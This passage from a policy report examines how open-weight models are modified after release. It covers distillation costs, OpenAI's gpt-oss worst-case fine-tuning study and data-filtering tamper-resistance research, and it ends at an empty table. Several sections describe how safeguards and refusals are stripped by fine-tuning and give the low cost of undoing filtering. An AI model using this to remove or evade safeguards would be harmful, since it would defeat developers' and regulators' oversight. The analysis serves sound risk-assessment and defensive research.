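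None of these jobs comes close to a third of the original compute. Three passes come to about 13 billion tokens, which would be a third only if the original training had used fewer than 39 billion, and current models use trillions. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama student, fine-tuning added less than 0.1 per cent and would cost about $9,000 at $3 an hour. Producing the examples took DeepSeek another 5,000 chip-hours, which brings the added compute to about 0.2 per cent of the original. The cost is also far below the $5 million minimum in New York's abandoned distillation clause.

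The gains were uneven. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME, but only about half as high on programming and well below it on science. A regulator who looked only at the mathematics score would think the model is much stronger overall than it is.

Distillation also worked better than reinforcement learning on a model of the same size. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 rounds, and it scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled version. Early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters had brought no meaningful improvement.

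Other organisations can do this too. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* describes an independent 7-billion-parameter model that scored 52.7 per cent on the AIME, against 51.3 per cent for DeepSeek's own distilled model in the same test. But Hugging Face's model did worse on an easier set of maths problems. Distillation can also happen by accident. DeepSeek noticed that V3's pre-training web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up some of their knowledge.

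Newer methods combine the two kinds of training. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers and the teacher model scores every token, so the student gets detailed feedback on its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) finds that this feedback makes much better use of compute. It also notes that smaller models with stronger training often outperform larger general-purpose models in the fields the smaller models were trained for.

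Distillation needs a stronger teacher, so a modifier cannot use it to improve the world's best model. But most people who want to evade a threshold would not need to, because they could bring a model well below the threshold close to one above it in a single field.

### New ability or ability already there

Some of these gains may come from drawing out abilities the model already had. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 per cent. If the examples were about as long as DeepSeek's, one pass through them would take roughly 10^18 FLOP, or about 35 minutes on one chip at the speed used above.

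A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained weights. On this view, fine-tuning mostly taught the model to use long chains of reasoning.

Researchers test this idea with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises a model's score on the first attempt but not over hundreds of attempts, it has made the model more reliable without extending what the model can solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern. After reinforcement learning, models produced solutions that their base models could already generate, and the range of problems they could solve often shrank as training went on. Distillation, by contrast, gave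 models new ways of reasoning from a teacher model.

DeepSeek's formula shows why reinforcement learning might have this limit. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong and earn the same reward, none has an advantage over the others, so the algorithm learns nothing from that problem. The title of a November 2026 paper, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, describes the same limit.

A trainer may be able to get around this by starting with easier problems, which the model sometimes solves, and building up to harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that pass@k rose substantially after training in several experiments on artificial tasks designed to separate basic skills from combinations of them.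 A review from the same month, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), treats the question as unresolved.

The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that about 86 per cent of the total strengthening of a model's internal features happened in the first 50 steps of training. Most of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format. When the researchers continued for 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, even on a lenient measure that did not depend on format. They consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning.

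For a capability threshold, the distinction between learning something new and becoming more reliable matters less than it may seem. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. If a computer can check the answers, a user can already make 100 attempts and has a 63 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. Training that raises the success rate to 70 per cent saves him time but gives him little he could not already get. But if checking each answer takes an expensive laboratory experiment, he cannot check 100 of them. A more reliable model would then help him far more, even though it has learned nothing new in the researchers' sense.

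### What modifiers gained in 2026

By 2026, outside companies were applying further reinforcement learning to open-weight models that had already received a great deal of it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model built on Kimi K3. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes a smaller project that trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,200 long tasks for software agents.

| Test | Kimi K3, before and after | Qwen3.8-27B, before and after |
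|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 (4.1 for Qwen), long command-line tasks | 21.5 → 27.3 | 5.6 → 12.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version | 88.3 → 92.8 | 73.0 → 75.5 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, software engineering | 68.5 → 73.0 | 42.2 → 46.2 |
| FrontierCode 1.1, programming | 44.2 → 50.0 | |
| GPQA Diamond, science | | 89.2 → 90.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | | 33.9 → 34.3 |

These gains are much smaller than R1's. RadixArk more than doubled its model's score on the hardest agent test, but the model barely improved on expert questions. Cognition's model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode but scored only about half as high as Fable on Terminal-Bench 4. The gains are probably smaller because the original developers had already made the easy improvements. Cognition says Kimi K3 had undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding before its release.

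The cost was also higher. RadixArk used 144 chips for 18 days, or about 62,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $190,000 at $3 per chip-hour. At the speed in the Commission's example, this amounts to at most about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That would exceed a third of the original training compute only if Qwen3.8-27B was pre-trained on fewer than about 2 trillion tokens, which is very unlikely for a current model. However, a modifier who could not estimate the original compute would have to use the Commission's fallback figure for models in the lower class, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a project of RadixArk's size could well exceed.

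Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, also says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that complete post-training at the level of the best models is rapidly moving out of reach for people without large resources. This is somewhat reassuring for a regulator worried about general ability. It is less reassuring about a narrow skill that the original developer never tried to improve, because easy gains may remain there.

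### More computation at the time of use

A user can also improve a model's results without training it. The user can let the model reason for longer before it answers, have it make many attempts and then pick the best, or let it keep working on a task through hundreds of actions. All three methods use more computation per task and leave the weights unchanged.

R1 reasons for longer on harder problems. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for the easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. Overall, it averaged 8,793 tokens and solved 61.8 per cent of the problems, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised R1's AIME score from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent, but raised GPT-4o's only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, so extra computation helps more once a model has been trained to use it.

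Muennighoff and colleagues made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its text whenever it would have stopped. This raised its AIME score from 50 to 57 per cent.

The number of tokens an agent can use may determine whether testers notice a dangerous skill. In AISI's tests of narrow hacking tasks, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 per cent. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, therefore recommends testing with large token budgets. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens could rate a model below a capability threshold that it would cross if a user let it run longer.

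This computation is small beside training. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so 50 million tokens from Kimi K3 would take around

2 × 104 billion × 50 million ≈ 10^19 FLOP,

or a millionth of the European threshold. Unlike the cost of training, though, it comes up again for every user and every task.

Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing whether an attack succeeded. It helps less on tasks that depend on factual knowledge, because a model cannot recall a fact it never learned, however long it reasons. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, every model AISI tested on a set of medical questions stopped improving within the standard budget. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive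 Tasks Yet* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of 14 models on knowledge-based tasks.

### General ability and dangerous skills

The evidence on general ability gives some support to a compute threshold. None of these experiments used a few per cent of the original compute to turn a weak model into one that matched the best models in general ability. R1 came closest, but it started from one of the strongest open base models of its time. Broad knowledge still seems to come mostly from pre-training, and Lu also attributes it to that stage.

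Extra training that uses less than 0.1 per cent of the original compute can greatly improve a single skill, particularly when a stronger model supplies worked examples. Such training would not reach a threshold set at a third of the original compute, or even one set at a hundredth. However, the best evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and how far it applies to a dangerous skill depends on the skill.

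Hacking resembles programming in that a computer can check whether an attempt worked, so both reinforcement learning and longer attempts should help. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters for security tasks and found that their scores rose as the number of attempts per task increased to five. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) proposes that testers assume an attacker has a fixed compute budget, which can be used to improve the model beforehand or to run it for longer during the attack. Improvements made beforehand tend to carry over to other tasks, while computation during the attack helps mainly with the current task. The paper assumes that the attacker gets no outside help, so its method would not account for any capability gained by distilling a stronger model.

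Help with a biological weapon should be harder to add with a small amount of extra training, because it depends more on specialised knowledge and no program can quickly check whether a laboratory procedure would work. This reasoning is plausible but not safe to rely on, since worked examples can teach a model knowledge as well as style. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that when OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible, the model improved most in biology, although on average it stayed below the company's closed model, o3.

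## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the modified model before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone change them. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make this model by removing its safeguards, training it to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and testing the results.

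OpenAI did this voluntarily. By Epoch AI's estimate, gpt-oss-120b falls in the EU's lower class, and California had not yet passed SB 53.

### What "High" means

The capability threshold in the study comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cyber security, and for the use of AI to improve AI. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at Critical creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

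In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. In cyber security, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

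These descriptions are hard to turn into a measurement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the biology threshold could mean helping 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. In practice, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative" score chosen in advance. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes an overall judgement, which top management can accept or reject.

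Under one clause, publishing a model's weights can trigger a new assessment, even if OpenAI already offers the model as a service. Under another, testers must approximate what someone determined to misuse the model could get out of it. This includes fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

### The modifier OpenAI had in mind

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on the study, assumes a modifier who has technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Since the biology threshold concerns novices, the test in effect involves both a skilled modifier who changes the model and a novice who later uses it.

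According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, which would cost $6.3 million at $3 an hour. At that rate, $1 million would buy about 16 per cent of those hours, and $2.1 million would buy a third. OpenAI's imagined modifier could therefore be above or below the threshold in the European one-third rule.

OpenAI first removed the model's safeguards by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. OpenAI then trained one version to research biology questions with a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions, where players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden code. It trained both versions with its own best methods, which few outsiders could match.

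OpenAI mainly compared the modified model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. If the modified model was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below High too. There was little room for error in biology, because OpenAI had recently begun to treat another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### Biology: mostly refusals and a browser

The paper reports four main biology tests. The expert scores come from scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience, except on the first test, where the score is an approximate baseline.

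| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below | Below |
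| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Below |

The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. After modification, it beat the expert baseline, so its refusals had hidden an ability it already had. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The model remained weak at finding mistakes in laboratory work, even after training on that skill. Having several copies vote on an answer did not help either.

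SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran further tests. On average the modified model scored about as well as o3, although SecureBio judged it less reliable and less thorough. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High.

### Cyber security: almost no gain

OpenAI trained the cyber version on 264 puzzles and kept a harder, professional-level set for the final test. Given 12 attempts at each professional puzzle, the modified model scored 3 percentage points below o3. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model, including o3, completed any of these scenarios without help.

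This result is surprising, given how much a little extra training can improve programming. One reason is that the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model rarely found anything useful on the web, and most of its failures were general, such as mismanaging its time or abandoning a promising approach. It had extensive training in that kind of work before release, so the easy improvements had probably been made already. The training set was also small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

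OpenAI tried other methods, but none added more than four points. Repeated attempts were more promising. OpenAI fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker who searches published code for flaws on his own computer can make that many attempts, but one who tries to break into a live system risks discovery each time he fails.

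### A second test, against other open models

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would give the public much that downloadable models did not already offer. It compared the modified gpt-oss with DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The modified model was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly ahead of R1 on published procedures, and clearly ahead of all three on unpublished procedures. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

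OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the models it was compared with, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. If OpenAI had fine-tuned the other models too, they would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have looked like an even smaller advance over them. That supports the decision to release it, but it also means that people could make the existing models more dangerous than these scores suggest.

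The modified gpt-oss would have been a larger advance if OpenAI had released gpt-oss before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. Those two models appeared while OpenAI was still testing, and they proved competitive with the modified model in biology. SecureBio had compared the modified model only with R1 and found it 3 to 5 points better.

A rule that limits only the added risk can therefore allow the total risk to grow large through a series of small steps. Suppose each new model is allowed to beat the best existing open one by up to four points on some dangerous skill. After five releases, the best score could have risen by 20 points, although no single release added more than four. OpenAI recognises this problem in its paper and recommends that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

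### What the outside reviewers wanted

OpenAI invited outside comments on its method from SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created the test on unpublished procedures.

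One recommendation was to drop the test on published procedures from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this, saying the test provided a safety signal that nothing else did. It also declined to rerun every test with a method that generates several answers and keeps the best, because it expected little further gain.

The test on published procedures mattered particularly to METR (2025) because OpenAI's earlier measurements had put o3 above the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. Much of the case for placing o3, and any model no better than it, below High therefore seemed to rest on this one test. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High and to justify them.

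OpenAI first answered that it makes the decision through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them. The verdict could depend on those thresholds. For example, a model that scored 70 per cent on practical knowledge would beat a strong individual expert, who scores 63 per cent, but not the experts' most common answers, which score 80 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell which comparison, if either, counts towards High.

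During the review, OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

### How long the verdict lasts

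The study gives good evidence that in August 2025 a very capable team, with a limited set of data, could not make gpt-oss-120b clearly outperform o3. It is weaker evidence about what anyone will ever be able to do with the weights. The Preparedness Framework treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Someone modifying the model might have more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and publishes the new weights, which other people then develop further. The start-up need not intend any harm. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, although open licences encourage this kind of shared work.

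Training on new data could also make a modified model more dangerous. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data and roughly halved the amount from several other biology datasets. To estimate the gain from restoring this data, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. The two did about equally well in biology, which suggests that restoring the data would bring no quick gain. But the comparison involved two different models and a partial cut, so it cannot rule out a gain from large amounts of specialised text. The paper lists further pre-training as one of the steps that might have produced a more dangerous model.

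The largest change since the study is probably that there are stronger models to learn from. OpenAI tried and failed to improve its cyber version by using successful solutions from a forerunner of o3. But no model in the study could get through the simulated networks unaided, so none could supply worked solutions to them. Closed models then improved quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. By August 2026 OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cyber security, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at Critical.

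A modifier can now also use a much stronger open model, such as Kimi K3, as a teacher. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill thirty-five 80-gigabyte chips, so anyone who wants a capable hacking model on a single chip has a reason to distil it into a smaller model like gpt-oss. It is unknown whether distillation would take gpt-oss-120b over the High threshold, and the 2025 study is not enough to determine the answer.

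OpenAI's framework commits it to reassess its tests as techniques improve, but a new conclusion would not let it recall weights it has already released. OpenAI also relied on the original worst-case study when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of gpt-oss models fine-tuned to classify content, because the new training had included no additional biology or cyber data. That is reasonable for a narrow update made soon after the study, but would be much less so if methods had improved for several years.

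### Were later open models tested this way?

At least one other American developer has run a similar study. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company tested its open-weight Inkling models in July 2026. The company fine-tuned the models to draw out their worst-case capabilities and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. One of these organisations, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cyber security and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

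Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This answers the second of OpenAI's two questions, a year later and against stronger competitors. The company recognised that matching other models is not enough, and considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. In its account, it does not say whether the model is above or below a fixed capability threshold like High.

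The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, appear not to have published a comparable study of their main models. Most public evidence about the dangers of those models comes from other organisations, which have generally tested them as released.

Two governments began testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot AI offered the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model's hacking skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the best American models at attacking software, but ahead of GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks. TechInformed adds that UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.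 Their overall estimate was less certain than those for the other models because it rested on a single benchmark.

CAISI had also evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, after its release in November 2025. CAISI tested the model on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

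If a model refuses nothing, testing it as released already shows what it can do without safeguards. In OpenAI's study, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so testing such a model with a browser might reveal most of what a worst-case study would. It would still miss any capabilities that someone could add by training the model with specialised data or a stronger teacher model.

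Outsiders can run part of this test once the weights are public. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides software that removes a model's safeguards and measures how much its dangerous capabilities rise. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the rise was greater in larger models. A regulator could use such a tool to check a developer's results, but only after people had begun downloading the model.

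### Company rules, and what a failed test would mean

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly calls for fine-tuning tests before model weights are released, but OpenAI can change that policy at any time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August 2026, as its models approached or reached the Critical level. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also summarises how the company meets the EU's code of practice. That code covers fine-tuning attacks. Thinking Machines says that every release must include safety testing, including tests of what happens when someone removes the guardrails. It describes this as an approach to release and has not set fixed thresholds.

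OpenAI approved gpt-oss for release after the study, so it never had to decide what to do with an open-weight model that could reach High. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at High needs effective safeguards against misuse before release. The framework's main examples are refusals, monitoring users and limiting who gets access, none of which a developer can enforce once the weights are public. A High rating would therefore normally rule out releasing the weights, unless the developer could build safeguards that survive retraining.

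The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer has already released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, show that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition would be hard to meet if both models were open, because anyone modifying them could remove the safeguards from either.

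## Deep Ignorance: training open models to resist later change

Fine-tuning can cheaply remove the refusals that developers teach open-weight models after pre-training. Instead of relying on refusals, a developer could change how it builds the model, much as California wants pistol makers to redesign guns that are too easy to convert. The most promising approach so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model lacks it rather than refusing to share it.

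### Resistance as a cost

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make this laborious. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by how much further training a model withstands before it regains the ability its safeguard blocks, usually to the level of a similar model that never had the safeguard.

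Researchers often count this training in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and an algorithm then adjusts the weights once. A batch can hold a few thousand tokens or a few hundred thousand, so tokens or FLOP are a fairer way to compare training runs. Dollar figures usually cover only the computing time, not the cost of finding suitable text and learning how to do the work.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported a method that withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few. According to *TamperBench* (2026), research on new defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have found that the best withstand only several hundred. *TamperBench* also tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, and the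 defences added after pre-training largely failed. Outside tests deserve more weight here because someone modifying a model can use whichever method works fastest.

### Filtering out the biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) designed a two-stage filter for training data and trained several language models from scratch to test whether the effects of filtering would last longer.

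In the first stage, a program checked each document against a list of terms such as "pathogen", which another language model had extracted from 24,453 texts on sensitive biology. About 92 per cent of the web documents passed and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and documents that scored above a set level were left out. The classifier was trained on about 198,000 examples, including ordinary biology, so it could keep harmless documents that mentioned pathogens.

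Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The classifier added less than 1 per cent to that compute. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more specialised and instructional material.

| Model | Documents removed from the web text | Documents removed from the later text |
|---|---|---|
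| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Weak filter | 8.4%, by the word list alone | 5.0%, by both stages |
| Strong filter | 8.4%, by the word list alone | 9.4%, by the word list alone |

The strong filter was cruder because it discarded everything the word list flagged. To give every model the same amount of training, the researchers used some of the remaining text twice when training on filtered data.

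Deep Ignorance also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen topic. The paper tested circuit breaking alone and with a second technique that strengthens it. It left out the method from Tamirisa and colleagues because other researchers had found that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged models' general abilities.

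### What the filtered models knew

The researchers tested models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to making weapons. They did not test whether a model could help to make one. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version, in which the model never sees the choices side by side and a program checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

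On the first version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly more. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

Filtering had only minor effects on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, with no apparent net loss outside biology. The tests covered school and college biology but left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with what the filter removes. The study therefore doesn't measure how much less useful a filtered model would be to a legitimate virologist.

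### Ten thousand steps

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on unrelated text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Companies often retrain open-weight models for ordinary purposes, so they could accidentally remove a safeguard like circuit breaking.

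Stephen Casper, one of the study's leaders, said in a University of Oxford statement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is too strong. The 305 million tokens were less than 0.06 per cent of the original training, or about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which is far below the threshold in the European one-third rule. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats that amount of training as enough to recover the lost performance and puts the cost of one run at about $50. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates about $200.

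O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount", since someone who can run 100 steps can easily run more. They expect getting suitable text to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and the researchers had the texts ready-made. Someone who had to assemble truly dangerous material might need tens of thousands of dollars and an expert's help. It is unknown how good such a collection would have to be, and only one modifier would have to pay for it.

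### Information supplied at the time of use

A filtered model can still use information that a user or a search tool provides. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, asked with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

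The researchers add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This is a good answer when the danger lies in a single fact, but a weaker one when the user needs the model to explain the material or apply it to a particular problem. In OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, a web browser accounted for part of the gain in biology.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency without any precise knowledge. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping the model would learn the wrong facts. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

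Filtering may work less well in commercial models. Casper and colleagues describe the filter OpenAI used for gpt-oss as ineffective, and think success may depend on how the filtering is done. Developers rarely publish those details, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

### A challenge to the result

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the resistance of the Deep Ignorance models is an artefact of how the models are represented. The same model can be represented by different sets of numbers that produce identical answers but respond differently to further training. After a change of representation that took little computation, the strongly filtered model learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered one. A different change removed no knowledge from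 the unfiltered model but made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

These runs lasted only 293 steps, and the researchers repeated each three times. On questions kept out of the training, the filtered model still scored 54 per cent against 60, a gap that could be due to chance. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion about Deep Ignorance to these runs, which cannot show what would happen over 10,000 steps. The runs do make the original comparison less convincing, because it did not include the fastest known way to retrain each model. Rosati and colleagues also make a wider mathematical argument that a model proven to lack some information may still learn it quickly.

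### Protein models trained without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of these models and have often relied on filtering to make them safer. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms.

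The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins, with larger models losing more performance, but did about as well as before on other proteins. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, at most about 0.4 per cent of the original training compute, and cost less than $80.

The price excludes data collection, which costs little here because most of the relevant sequences are public. The tests measured how well the models predict proteins, so they do not show how dangerous the models would be. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering in biological models slows or deters misuse but does not block it. It adds that language models can now help people remove such safeguards, which reduces the skill required.

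### Does resistance grow with size?

Several studies in 2026 trained the same kind of model at different sizes to look for a trend, though all these models were smaller than those in Deep Ignorance. Most of the studies used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was only about a thirtieth. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, up to 5 billion parameters. They also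 developed a way to store sensitive knowledge in separate modules, which a developer can remove before release. Models with these modules removed resisted retraining about as well as filtered models did, but they were retrained on only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a better-equipped modifier to recover some of the ability.

A wide gap before retraining does not guarantee that closing it will take much retraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the amount of retraining directly. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model later needed to match an unfiltered one.

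| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering words and phrases | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
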